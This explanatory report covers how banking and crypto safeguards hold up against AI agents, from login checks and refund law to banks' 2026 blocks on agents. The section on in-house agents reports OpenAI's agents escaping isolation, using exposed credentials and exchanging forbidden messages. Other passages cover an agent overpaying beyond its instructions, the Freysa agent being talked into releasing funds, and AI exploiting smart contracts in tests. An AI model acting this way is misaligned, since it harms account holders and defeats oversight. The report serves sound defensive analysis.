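A login check tests whether a user has the right proof, such as a password, a registered phone or a fingerprint. Banks keep adding new kinds of proof. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), a notice of terms that took effect on 24 November, mentions biometric checks, trusted devices and approvals through the bank's app. These measures make a stolen password less useful by itself.

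But even a correct login cannot show what an agent will do next.

EU law adds a check on the payment itself. Before a bank accepts an online payment, it generally needs two different kinds of proof from the customer. Her approval holds only for a particular amount and payee, so if she approves €60 to her phone company, nobody can use that approval to send €900 to someone else. This check suits AI agents better than a login check, though it still depends on her reading the screen before she approves.

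### Limits and fraud monitoring

Payment limits cap a loss even if no one knows who caused it. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* limits most customers to $50,000 per online bill payment from a checking account, and the bank can lower the limit for a customer or payment it considers risky. Few households keep that much in a checking account, so the standard limit does little to protect a typical saver. A customer who keeps $300 in a separate account for her AI agent is much better protected.

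Fraud monitoring compares each payment with the customer's habits and with known frauds. According to UK Finance, British banks stopped about 70p of every pound that criminals tried to take through unauthorised fraud in 2025.

Banks can't simply make the monitoring stricter, because honest payments vastly outnumber fraudulent ones. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its software catches 90 of them and wrongly stops one in every 1,000 honest payments. That is about 1,000 false alarms a day, or 11 for every fraud it catches. Now suppose AI agents make 100,000 of the honest payments, and the software stops one in 100 of those because they differ from the ones customers make themselves. False alarms nearly double, to about 1,900 a day, without the bank catching any more fraud.

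### The time left to stop a payment

Banks can often still stop or recover a transfer for a while after the customer's balance falls. Ordinary US transfers go through the ACH network, which handles them in batches, and the two banks settle later that day or within a day or two. The sending bank may be able to stop the payment before settlement. After that, the receiving bank can sometimes freeze the money if it is still in the recipient's account.

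Instant payments remove most of that time. FedNow, which the Federal Reserve launched in 2023, moves money between banks in seconds at any hour, and the payment is final once it settles. EU rules give banks ten seconds to complete an instant payment in euros. The bank has to decide whether to block a suspicious payment before the money leaves, because it can't count on a later review to stop it.

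Lawmakers have restored some of the delay. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Banks in the euro area must check whether the payee's name matches the account and warn the customer if it doesn't. The name check helps a customer who has mistyped an account number, but it helps less if an AI agent sees the warning and the customer doesn't.

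After an instant payment goes through, the sending bank can ask for the money back, but the receiving bank usually doesn't have to agree. An FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen money, and in 2024 it froze about two thirds of the money in the cases it took on. That was a small fraction of all the losses reported to the FBI that year, because most cases never reach the team in time.

### A second copy of the ledger

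These measures protect individual payments, while Sheltered Harbor protects account records. The US financial industry created this non-profit after a series of cyberattack exercises. Each night, participating banks copy their customers' account data into a common format, encrypt it, and store it apart from their own networks in a form that nobody can alter. If an attack destroyed a bank's main systems and ordinary backups, the bank could load the copy onto another platform and give customers access to their balances.

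This scheme directly addresses the worst case in the UK's National Risk Register, an attack that wipes financial records. But it is voluntary, and it restores one bank's data at a time, so it cannot keep a shared payment network running. A bank using it would also have to reconstruct any payments made since the last copy.

A backup would not return the stolen $900 either, because a copy made the night after the theft contains the lower balance. Deposit insurance would not return the money because it covers bank failures, not theft from accounts.

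### Who pays for a theft

In the US, the main protection is Regulation E, a federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. If a thief steals a customer's password, her share of the loss depends on how quickly she reports it. If she learns of the theft on Monday and tells the bank by Wednesday, she loses at most $50. If she waits until the following week, and the thief takes $900 on Friday, she can lose up to $500. If she ignores her statements for more than 60 days, she can lose any amount to later transfers until she reports the problem. Being careless with the password does not increase her share.

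Wells Fargo gives itself ten business days to decide whether there was an error. If it needs longer, it can take up to 45 days, but it normally has to credit the disputed money to the customer's account while it investigates, so she can still pay her rent.

The protection has large gaps. It does not cover business accounts, and Wells Fargo's agreement excludes wire transfers, which are often the largest payments a household makes. The protection also excludes payments that a customer is tricked into sending herself, so she normally bears the loss. The bank has to bear most of the loss if a scammer tricks her into revealing her password and then uses it to make a transfer, because that transfer is unauthorised.

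UK banks generally have to refund a customer for an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, though they can deduct up to £35 in some cases. Since 7 October 2024, they have also had to refund most people whom criminals trick into sending money by domestic bank transfer. This refund can be up to £85,000, though the bank may deduct £100, and it normally arrives within five business days. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives the receiving bank a reason to close the scammer's account. The bank can refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

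The EU's rules fall between the two. Banks must refund unauthorised payments by the next day, and customers who were not grossly negligent can lose at most €50. But customers have no general right to a refund for payments they were tricked into making. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a new regulation that would make banks refund customers deceived by criminals posing as the bank. It will apply only after a transition period.

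A British customer could therefore get a full refund after an AI-enabled theft while an American customer robbed with the same tool bears the whole loss. Refunds do not reduce the total loss, but they give banks a reason to prevent it.

### When the agent has the customer's password

Suppose a customer gives an AI agent her password and asks it to pay a $60 phone bill, but it sends $900 to a stranger. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer makes it without actual authority and she gets no benefit from it. But if she gave that person access, their transfers count as authorised until she tells the bank that they no longer have permission. Under the rule's official commentary, for example, she is fully liable if a family member or co-worker she gave access to goes beyond what she allowed.

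If an agent is like the co-worker, she has lost the $900. Beliūnas (2026) takes roughly this view in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, describing a shared password as a transfer of liability. But Colliander (2026) points out in *Bankerna*, a Swedish report on the American banks' terms, that no regulator or court had decided whether an agent counts as such an authorised person.

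A customer can usually judge her co-worker better than her software, which is one reason to doubt the comparison. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe that the user sets the goal while the agent chooses the means, and the developer may know about weaknesses unknown to the user. They add that people's legal responsibility for human agents and machines depends on what they could have foreseen and what precautions they took. Their paper is about regulated firms, but the point applies at least as strongly to a customer who wanted an agent to pay her phone bill.

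Reed and colleagues also cite a United Nations model law on automated contracts. It makes the user of an automated system responsible for what the system does, unless the other side knew or should have known that the user did not intend the system's actions. A similar rule for bank payments would make customers responsible for most ordinary mistakes, but a bank that ignored obvious signs of trouble would have to pay.

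If a rogue AI system obtained the password without anyone giving it access, a bank could argue that Regulation E doesn't cover the theft. The rule was drafted with little thought of AI. It refers to transfers that a "person" makes, and software is not legally a person. The argument would probably fail, because a court could treat the company running the system as the person.

Under European law, liability depends first on whether the customer consented to the payment. The bank has to prove that she did, and a record that somebody used her password is not enough by itself. The bank could still argue that she was grossly negligent in sharing the password. The rules are clearer if she uses a company licensed to start payments for customers. Her bank must refund an unauthorised payment first and can then recover the money from that company if it was at fault.

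The UK's refund rule for scams protects customers who are deceived by a criminal. It is unclear whether the rule applies if the criminal deceives only a customer's AI agent and the customer never sees the payment.

### What the banks wrote, and what regulators said

American banks have tried to settle in their contracts who is responsible for an AI agent's transactions. Wells Fargo's new terms treat them as "initiated and authorized directly by you" (Faisal, 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). Colliander reports that the customer is responsible even when the agent exceeds its instructions, and that the bank does not commit to checking the agent's authority or monitoring its transactions. JPMorgan's terms of 27 October also put the losses on customers who give outside AI access to their accounts. Citi went further in November, making customers responsible even if a hacker breaks into the AI tool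 or the tool leaks their passwords.

The banks may not be able to enforce all of these terms. Wells Fargo's and JPMorgan's apply only as far as the law permits, and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, does not let customers waive their rights under it. Citi's clause on hacked tools looks the hardest to enforce. The customer gave the AI tool access to the account but gave the hacker none, so a transfer by the hacker would ordinarily be unauthorised.

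Wells Fargo also wants customers to withdraw an agent's permission promptly, keep proof that they did, and show it if the bank asks. A spokesperson said customers can withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't see it. The concern is reasonable, but in a lawsuit over an unauthorised transfer, the Act puts the burden of proof on the bank. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that she told the agent to stop but it carries on. Under Regulation E, the answer probably depends on whether the customer also told the bank. A customer who wants to stop using an agent should therefore tell both the bank and the agent's developer, and change her password.

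Even with good records, the customer and the bank may disagree about what she authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported from an industry conference in November that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Kacy Kim, who teaches marketing at Bryant University, told Wired that people approve goals rather than each click. If a customer tells an agent to "find me a cheap flight" and it buys a $900 ticket, she and the bank could disagree about whether she wanted it and both be telling the truth.

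By the end of 2026, regulators had identified the problem but not resolved it. A review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, led by Sheldon Mills, warned that regulators might not be able to find anyone responsible for what AI systems decide. At the Federal Reserve, Barr wanted proof that a customer had agreed to the particular action. In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses caused by AI agents onto customers. The state's conclusion could matter well beyond California because the largest banks use similar terms nationwide.

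### The blocks of October and November 2026

The banks also tried to keep outside agents from moving money at all. The first announcements came about a week before the Axios report of 22 October, so that report did not cause them. On 14 October, Bank of America told CNBC that it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who would be liable for their payments. Five days later, Albu (2026) reported in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that the bank wanted a person to approve money leaving an account. The bank was also working with agent providers to prevent cases where customers could not trace funds that an agent had moved.

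JPMorgan said on its third-quarter results call that it would block agents from client accounts. Citi said it did not let outside agents log in or make transactions, though customers could still give certain open banking providers read-only access. On 27 October, the day JPMorgan's new terms appeared, Bank of America warned customers against giving agents their logins. PNC changed its terms in November, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar message. Wells Fargo reserved the right to block some tools, but it also wrote its terms on the assumption that other agents would still get into accounts.

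Read-only access is the most useful of these measures because it prevents the agent from moving money, where its mistakes would be costliest, though the agent may still expose private information. Requiring human approval protects the customer less but lets the agent do more. The agent can prepare a payment, and the customer has a chance to notice that $900 is going to a stranger before approving it.

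A contract term protects differently from either, by moving the loss to the customer, who may then become more careful. It does not stop the payment, and it may even weaken the bank's reason to improve its checks, since the bank no longer expects to pay for their failures.

### The complaint about choice and competition

Critics say the blocks also protect banks from competition. A read-only agent can tell a customer about a better savings rate but cannot move her money to get it. Albu notes that the restrictions came as US lenders were telling regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more.

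Luca Cian, a professor at the University of Virginia, told Wired that banks were locking out other companies' agents while developing their own. Citi's new terms do not apply to its own agents. A bank's assistant might be safer, because the bank can see what the customer asked for and control what the assistant does. But the bank has little reason to let it recommend a competitor's savings account.

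The safety reasons for blocking agents are still real. Sharing a password gives an agent far more power than most tasks need, and a bank would be foolish to accept unlimited payments from software when nobody knows who is liable. Few people have lost much from the blocks so far. Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at Forrester, told Wired that most consumers did not even know what agents were. People will lose more from the blocks if agents become better and more popular.

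If an outside agent met the same standards as a bank's own, with a separate login, strict limits and the customer's approval for each payment, the bank would find it hard to justify blocking it on safety grounds. Beliūnas reports that some of the banks behind the blocks were helping to design an official route for Meta's assistant. That suggests the blocks may not last, though a route that only the largest AI companies can use would do little for competition.

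Britain and the EU already have a model for this. Banks there must let licensed companies start payments with a customer's consent, without the customer giving them unlimited access. In the US, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule in 2024 to help customers share their account data with other companies, but began reconsidering it the next year. That rule was mainly about data, so even if it were fully revived, it would leave open much of the argument about agents that move money.

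### Agents that work for the bank

A bank's own AI agents start inside its systems, so blocking outside agents does not stop them. An in-house agent with too much access might never face a customer login check. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (23 November 2026) reported that several large and mid-sized banks were tightening limits on AI agents after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

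Banking and industry sources told Reuters that banks were separating AI agents from critical systems and restricting their credentials and the systems they could use. Banks were also keeping test environments separate from live systems. One source described limits on how long agents could run and measures to prevent them from accessing passwords and records. Banks were also adding agents to the programs that control employees' access, so an agent that drafts customer letters should have no more power over the ledger than a clerk with the same job.

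These steps match what went wrong at OpenAI quite closely. Its agents used exposed credentials, exchanged messages they were not supposed to, and continued for days. A time limit or a smaller set of credentials could have reduced the damage, though neither would have changed the agents' goals. But OpenAI also thought it had isolated its agents, so a bank that relies on isolation needs an independent way to notice when it fails.

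The sources were anonymous, and their account does not show how many banks had finished the work. It also does not show that an in-house agent had taken customers' money. The banks were responding to what had happened at other companies. One source said that the Hugging Face attack had also made banks slower to adopt the latest models.

Banks were also preparing backup plans in case they had to shut an agent down. If agents do essential work and nobody left at the bank can do it, the bank has to choose between keeping a dangerous agent running and having an outage.

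### Independent layers and shared flaws

Several imperfect protections can be very strong together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a bad payment has to get past a login check, a fraud monitor and an approval in the customer's app, and each fails once in 100 tries. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million tries (100 × 100 × 100).

Now suppose the three layers share a piece of software, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that a flaw in it defeats all of them. The total chance of failure is then about 1,001 in a million, almost all of it from the shared flaw. Making each layer ten times more reliable, or adding a fourth layer that used the same software, would barely change the total. Halving the chance of the shared flaw would nearly halve it.

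Even that average makes the risk look more evenly spread than it is, because a software flaw usually persists from one payment to the next. If 1,000 banks each ran different software with a one in 1,000 chance of such a flaw, about 999 of them would stop nearly all fraudulent payments, and one would stop none until somebody fixed the flaw. If all 1,000 banks ran the same software, there would be a 99.9% chance that all were safe and a 0.1% chance that all were exposed at once. The average is the same, but only the second case threatens the whole system. A bank's past record would not show whether its software had the flaw, because the flaw might do no harm until somebody found it.

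A customer can remove layers even when all of them work as designed. If she gives an agent her password, the login check will let it in every time. With two layers left, the chance of a bad payment getting through rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If she also lets the agent approve its own payments, only the fraud monitor remains, and the chance is one in 100. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Bank of America's insistence on human approval, which keeps one layer out of the agent's control, is worth some inconvenience.

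### The safeguards and the four scenarios

Of the four scenarios, these safeguards work least well against an agent-driven run. Only measures that slow payments or keep agents from making them have much effect.

| Safeguard | Rogue AI system takes money | Criminals use AI | User-authorised agent errs | Agent-driven bank run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login checks | Help if the system lacks valid access | Help against stolen passwords, but not if the victim sends the money | Little help, because the login is genuine | No help |
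| Limits and fraud monitoring | Cap the loss and may stop the payment | Stop much of the fraud, but not all | Limits help; monitoring may miss the error | Limits may slow withdrawals |
| Human approval of each payment | Helps if the system cannot give the approval | Little help if the victim believes the criminal | Strong help if the customer reads the request | Slows agents, but frightened customers may approve |
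| Payment delays, recall and freezing | Help if somebody notices in time | Help if the victim reports quickly | May recover a mistaken payment | Delays buy time but may add to the fear |
| Refund rules | Probably protect the customer, though untested | US rules cover theft more than deception; UK rules cover most of both | Unclear; a US customer may bear the whole loss | No help, because nobody has stolen the money |
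| Blocks and read-only access for outside agents | Help against agents that use customers' logins | Little help against ordinary fraud | Strong help, because the agent cannot pay | Strong help, but customers can still withdraw money themselves |
| Limits on in-house agents | Strong help if the bank's own agent goes rogue | Help if a criminal misuses the bank's agent | No help with outside agents | No help with depositors' agents |
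| Separate backup records | Restore wiped records, but do not reverse a theft | Restore wiped records, but do not reverse a theft | No help | No help |

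## How the protection of crypto wallets differs

A thief needs only the owner's private key to steal $900 from a crypto wallet that she controls herself. The computers that maintain the blockchain do not compare the payment with her usual spending, as a bank would, or hold it for 72 hours while somebody investigates.

### No bank to correct the ledger

The transfer usually becomes final within minutes. The people who run the blockchain's computers could reverse it if enough of them agreed, but they almost never do. In 2016, after a thief took roughly $60 million of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, most of Ethereum's users adopted new software that returned the money. A minority kept using the old ledger, which survives as a separate currency. Someone who loses $900 can't expect users to do the same for them.

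The owner also has nobody to ask for a refund, because no company owes her the bitcoin in a wallet she holds herself.

Crypto holders have no deposit insurance, which matters when a company that holds their coins fails. The US scheme pays each depositor at a failed bank up to $250,000 but nothing for coins at a failed exchange. The lack of insurance matters less for theft, because deposit insurance does not cover theft from a bank account either.

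### Where the key is, and how many keys there are

The kind of wallet determines which protections remain.

| Wallet | Who can move the money | How the owner is most likely to lose it | What may still help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-held, online | Anyone who has the key | Somebody copies the key | Very little, unless the thief uses a company that freezes the coins |
| Self-held, offline | Anyone who has the device or the written key | She mislays the key or approves a bad transfer | A backup replaces a lost key but does not reverse a theft |
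| Custodial | The company, normally on the customer's instructions | Somebody steals her login, or the company is robbed or fails | The company's checks, delays and own money |
| Several signatures required | Enough of the key holders acting together | The signers all make the same mistake | One careful signer may be able to refuse |

An AI agent that breaks into a wallet owner's computer cannot copy a key she keeps offline. But she has to use the key whenever she spends, and she can still approve the wrong transfer when she does.

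Requiring several signatures guards against one bad decision or one stolen key. Suppose any two of a wallet's three keys can move the money, and a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each key in a given year. If the thefts are independent, his chance of getting at least two is about 1 in 3,400. The owner can also lose one key and still spend with the other two. If the wallet needed all three keys, the chance of theft would fall to 1 in a million, but losing any one key would lock the money away permanently. With a 1% yearly chance of losing each key, the owner would have about a 3% chance of being locked out each year.

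As with a bank's layers of security, this calculation assumes that each failure is independent of the others. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that something deceives all the signers at once, the risk to the two-of-three wallet rises more than fourfold, to about 0.13%.

### The theft from Bybit

Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, lost about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025 in the largest crypto theft on record, even though it kept the stolen coins offline and required several signatures to move them. According to CryptoSlate's *FBI confirms North Korea-backed Lazarus hackers stole $1.5 billion from Bybit*, the attackers tricked the signers into approving the transfer. Five days later, in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), the FBI blamed North Korea and asked exchanges and other crypto companies to block transactions from dozens of listed addresses.

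Anyone could look up those addresses on the blockchain, which is more than the public can see after a bank robbery, but this did not get much of the money back. Companies froze about $43 million within a day. In April, the exchange's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that 3.84% of the stolen funds were frozen, 68.57% were still traceable and 27.59% had "gone dark", according to The Defiant's *Bybit CEO Updates on $1.4 Billion Hack by North Korea's Lazarus Group*. The frozen share of the $1.4 billion is about $54 million.

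Investigators can watch stolen coins sit in a thief's wallet for months without being able to recover them. The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit's $1.5 Billion Hack* reports that more than $868 million had become untraceable, according to Bybit's own bounty website. The analysis firm Elliptic estimated that the thieves laundered over $1 billion in the first six months, according to Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea's Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing*.

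Police and exchanges can do most when stolen coins reach a company that knows its customers and can freeze their accounts. The issuers of the main stablecoins, which are tokens meant to stay worth one dollar, can also block particular addresses from moving their tokens. This makes stablecoins more like bank deposits than bitcoin and ether are, because bitcoin and ether have no issuer that can intervene after a theft.

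The search for the coins went poorly, but Bybit's clients lost nothing, according to a company press release, AAP's *Bybit 2025 Recap*. Many customers rushed to withdraw, and the release says the exchange processed over 350,000 withdrawal requests in the first 12 hours. In Fortune (2025), Zhou described "massive withdrawals" and said Bybit could cover the loss even if it never recovered the money.

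Silicon UK reported that Bybit rebuilt its reserves in under 72 hours, with nearly 447,000 ether in emergency funding from firms such as Galaxy Digital and FalconX. That was almost 90% of the roughly 500,000 ether stolen. The security firm Hacken then confirmed that the reserves more than covered customers' balances in the main currencies.

These firms acted as lenders of last resort, as a central bank does when it lends to solvent banks that are short of cash. But they had no duty to lend, and they could afford to lend partly because the thieves had robbed only one exchange. If the same flaw had emptied five exchanges in a weekend, some of the lenders might have been victims, and the others would have had good reason to keep their coins.

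Bitcoin fell only 3% and ether 4% as news of the theft spread. Trading conditions on Bybit itself took longer to recover. AAP's *New Glassnode Report*, another press release, says the gap between buying and selling prices widened drastically and conditions had largely recovered by May.

### How much thieves take

Chainalysis, a company that traces crypto payments, counted more than $3.4 billion in crypto stolen in 2025. AllMind's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*, which summarizes Chainalysis's findings, puts North Korea's share at about 59%. Fortune (2025) reported that the Bybit hack alone accounted for roughly 40% of the year's total, and that just three hacks made up more than two thirds.

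Chainalysis also counted 158,000 thefts from personal wallets, about three times as many as in 2022. Everything outside the three largest hacks came to about $1.1 billion, so if Chainalysis's total includes the personal wallet thefts, they averaged at most about $7,200 each. Like bank fraud, crypto theft therefore involves many modest losses, but a few very large ones make up most of the total.

Other companies give similar figures for North Korea's thefts. CrowdStrike estimated $2.02 billion, up 51% from 2024, according to Fortune (2026), and Elliptic estimated $2 billion. These estimates are not fully independent, because the firms study the same public ledgers and may rely on each other's judgments about who was responsible.

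No full count for 2026 exists yet. In the largest theft up to 21 April, hackers took about $300 million from Kelp DAO, a financial service that runs on a blockchain, according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026). Elliptic recorded twice as many attacks in January 2026 as in January 2025, though one month is a short period to judge by.

Some North Korean operatives used AI, but as a tool, so this was human misuse rather than rogue AI. The Bybit theft is good evidence of how much a capable attacker can take from a crypto company and keep, but not that an AI system would try. Thieves also take less than con artists do. In 2025, Americans reported losing about two and a half times as much to fake investments, mostly in crypto, as the value of all the crypto Chainalysis counted as stolen worldwide.

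### Programs that hold money, and agents that hold wallets

Some crypto is in smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold funds and pay them out according to rules in their code. A mistake in the code can let a stranger withdraw the money. This makes smart contracts an unusually direct way to test whether AI can steal money by exploiting a software flaw.

In *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (2025), Anthropic and its collaborators tested AI agents on copies of contracts that thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. The agents could have taken $4.6 million in total. Two of the models also examined 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. They found two new flaws, which could have been used to take $3,694, and running the cheaper of the two models cost $3,476. All the tests ran in simulation, so nobody lost any money.

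A profit of $218 would not attract many criminals, but it came from models that are now a year old, and models have improved quickly since then. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm reported that GPT-5.3-Codex could exploit 72% of the flaws in a similar test, compared with 32% for GPT-5, which was about six months older. Developers can use the same models to check a contract before they put money in it. That helps new contracts more than old ones, because developers cannot change the code of many old contracts.

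AI agents can also have their own wallets. Opening a bank account requires proof of identity, but creating a crypto wallet requires only a new private key, which any computer can generate. A wallet would therefore be much easier for a rogue AI system to get than a bank account.

Companies already sell wallets for AI agents. In February 2026, the US exchange Coinbase introduced one that lets the owner cap the agent's spending and keeps the private key where the AI model cannot read it. An agent that cannot read the key cannot leak it, and the cap limits spending even if the agent misbehaves. However, the agent can still make bad payments below the cap.

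In a public game in November 2024, developers gave an AI agent called Freysa a crypto wallet and told it never to release the money. Players paid to send it messages trying to get it to do so, and after 481 failed attempts, one persuaded it to send him about $47,000. The model was weak by today's standards, and everyone had agreed to play. But the transfer was final, whereas a bank might have reversed such a payment.

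### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

All of these wallets depend on mathematics that makes it practically impossible to work out a private key from its public key. Anyone who found a way to do this could take the coins without stealing the private key, even if the owner kept it offline. In the first week of December 2026, many investors began to fear that AI had found a way to do this.

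On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies said these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography" (quoted in Torpey, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*).

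Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that confirmed the source. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses that had always existed in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the two companies, the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and "aren't an immediate threat to the public".

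The companies did not disclose which algorithms were affected, the methods they used or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they restricted access to the findings. But they seem to be taking the problem seriously, since they will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, and critical systems sooner. They had previously planned to take several years. US and British authorities had set a target of early 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026).

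The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, an encryption standard used in online finance. bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), which relayed the report, added that no public evidence showed that anyone could use the findings to derive the private keys of bitcoin wallets. The lack of public evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the people who know the details are deliberately keeping them secret.

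#### The fall in bitcoin's price

Bitcoin's price fell before the details came out. On the evening of 2 December, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal". Bitcoin then fell from about $59,300 to about $50,900 by the next morning, its lowest since August 2024. The crypto market lost about $200 billion in 24 hours, nearly 60 times what thieves had taken in all of 2025.

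ifeng's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), a Chinese report based on the crypto news site CoinDesk, says bitcoin later sank to about $41,400, then recovered to $44,600 after the companies' joint statement. That left it down about 25% on the week. Trading platforms also forcibly closed $4.48 billion of investors' positions in 24 hours. An investor with $10,000 who borrows $40,000 can buy $50,000 of bitcoin, but a 20% fall wipes out her own money. The platform sells her coins before that happens, and the sale pushes the price down further for everyone else.

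The warnings do not explain the whole decline. Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, reports a fall of more than 40% since 4 September, at least a third of it before that week. Investors also expected higher interest rates, which tend to hurt risky assets.

Rumours made matters worse. When somebody asked Prince whether RSA-2048 had been cracked, he replied, "There are things worse than that," and later deleted the post. The investor Martin Shkreli spread a claim about an OpenAI breakthrough that two of the company's research leaders denied. Sabin says the lack of detail allowed such alarming interpretations, and worries that people will ignore the next warning even if the threat is as bad as it sounds. This is a real drawback of secrecy, but publishing the methods could have given thieves much more useful information than the rumours did.

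Selling was reasonable. A holder who suddenly saw a one in seven chance of bitcoin becoming worthless would value it about 14% lower, roughly the size of the first fall. Holders also had no way to test whether their own wallets were safe, and nobody would refund them if they weren't.

#### Why banks can repair this more easily

Banks rely on cryptography too, but investors reacted much less outside crypto. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, opened 0.6% lower on 3 December and European indices barely moved, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). Prince wrote that he thought "traditional banks will be ok" and that he held no crypto. He runs a security company, not a bank, but he had seen more than most people.

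A bank can replace its software, stop accepting the old kind of login and correct any false payments in its records. With bitcoin, many independent people have to agree on new software, and then owners have to move their coins to wallets that use it. Nobody can move the coins of an owner who has died or lost her key.

Some wallets are also more exposed than others. Many bitcoin addresses hide the public key until the owner first spends from them, so until then a thief has no public key to attack. Geoffrey Kendrick of the bank Standard Chartered estimated that about 2 million bitcoins are in self-held wallets whose public keys are already visible. At $44,600 each, they are worth about $89 billion. Kendrick thinks the problem is solvable, though a fix is harder to coordinate because no one is in charge of bitcoin. His bank cut its year-end forecast for bitcoin from $100,000 to $60,000. Gautam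 Chhugani, an analyst at Bernstein, was more hopeful that bitcoin's developers would upgrade it in time.

### Could wallet thefts reach the banks?

Crypto's size alone does not make it dangerous to banks. About 20 million bitcoins exist, worth roughly $890 billion at $44,600 each. The price had reached a record above $126,000 in October 2025 (The Korea Times, *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment*, 2026). By 3 December, the decline had erased almost $1.5 trillion (Tangermann, *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*, 2026).

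Thieves would have to steal about 440 times their 2025 total to take that much. The comparison is imperfect, since many holders had bought at low prices and lost only a paper profit. Still, share prices in London were near a record high on the day bitcoin crashed, which suggests that investors did not expect the losses to spread far, though banks could still be harmed through narrower links to crypto.

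One of these is a bank that depends on crypto companies for its deposits. Silvergate, a small California bank, had about $11.9 billion of such deposits at the end of September 2022. The exchange FTX collapsed in November, and by the end of the year the bank had $3.8 billion left. To pay the companies that withdrew, it sold $5.2 billion of bonds and lost $718 million on them. In March 2023 it announced that it would close. A wave of thefts could cause similar withdrawals if frightened crypto companies all needed their cash at once, although FTX's failure was not a hack.

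Stablecoins are the broader link, because their issuers keep reserves in bank deposits and in Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. In March 2023, Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, disclosed that $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion in reserves was stuck at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. USDC, which should be worth a dollar, fell below 88 cents.

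Even if Circle had lost all $3.3 billion, the rest of its reserves would have covered almost 92 cents of each dollar. Some holders sold for less than that. They could not redeem their tokens normally while banks were closed for the weekend, and they did not know what else might go wrong. The price recovered once the US government promised to protect all of the bank's depositors.

Trouble could also spread the other way, from stablecoins to banks and the Treasury market. If many holders redeemed their tokens at once, issuers would have to withdraw bank deposits and sell Treasury bills. Stablecoins were worth about $300 billion in late 2025, and Tether, the largest issuer, reported holding about $135 billion in US government debt. *Stablecoins and safe asset prices* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements working paper by Ahmed and Aldasoro, estimated that a $3.5 billion flow into stablecoins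 lowered the yield on three-month Treasury bills by about 0.025 percentage points, and that an equal outflow raised it by two to three times as much. These effects are small, but a panic could involve far larger outflows, and nobody knows whether the effect would grow in proportion.

A US law of July 2025, the GENIUS Act, will require stablecoin issuers to back every token with cash, short-term government debt or similar assets, and to be able to block tokens when they receive a lawful order. It takes effect by 18 January 2027. Good reserves make it easier for issuers to meet redemptions, but they don't stop people from asking for their money.

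Theft alone would not trigger those sales. If a thief takes $100 million of USDC, Circle still has the same reserves and owes the same amount, but to a different wallet, which it can block. The banks that hold the reserves would lose deposits only if the thief redeemed the tokens or if other holders panicked and redeemed theirs.

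## Would theft or an outage turn into a panic?

A theft or an outage at one bank threatens other banks only if people who have lost nothing start to withdraw their money. Depositors can do that quickly, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023, but no cyberattack has yet caused large-scale withdrawals.

### Silicon Valley Bank

SVB's customers were mainly technology start-ups and the investors who funded them. The bank had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to keep were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed, and it had only about $16 billion of capital. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on other bonds and a plan to raise new capital. Investors urged their start-ups to withdraw their money. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of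 all deposits, and regulators closed the bank the morning after.

The run on SVB therefore began with reasonable doubts about the bank's solvency. Even a PYMNTS article on how an AI hack might start a run attributes SVB's collapse to interest-rate risk, a shortage of cash and concentrated depositors, and says AI and fraud did not cause it.

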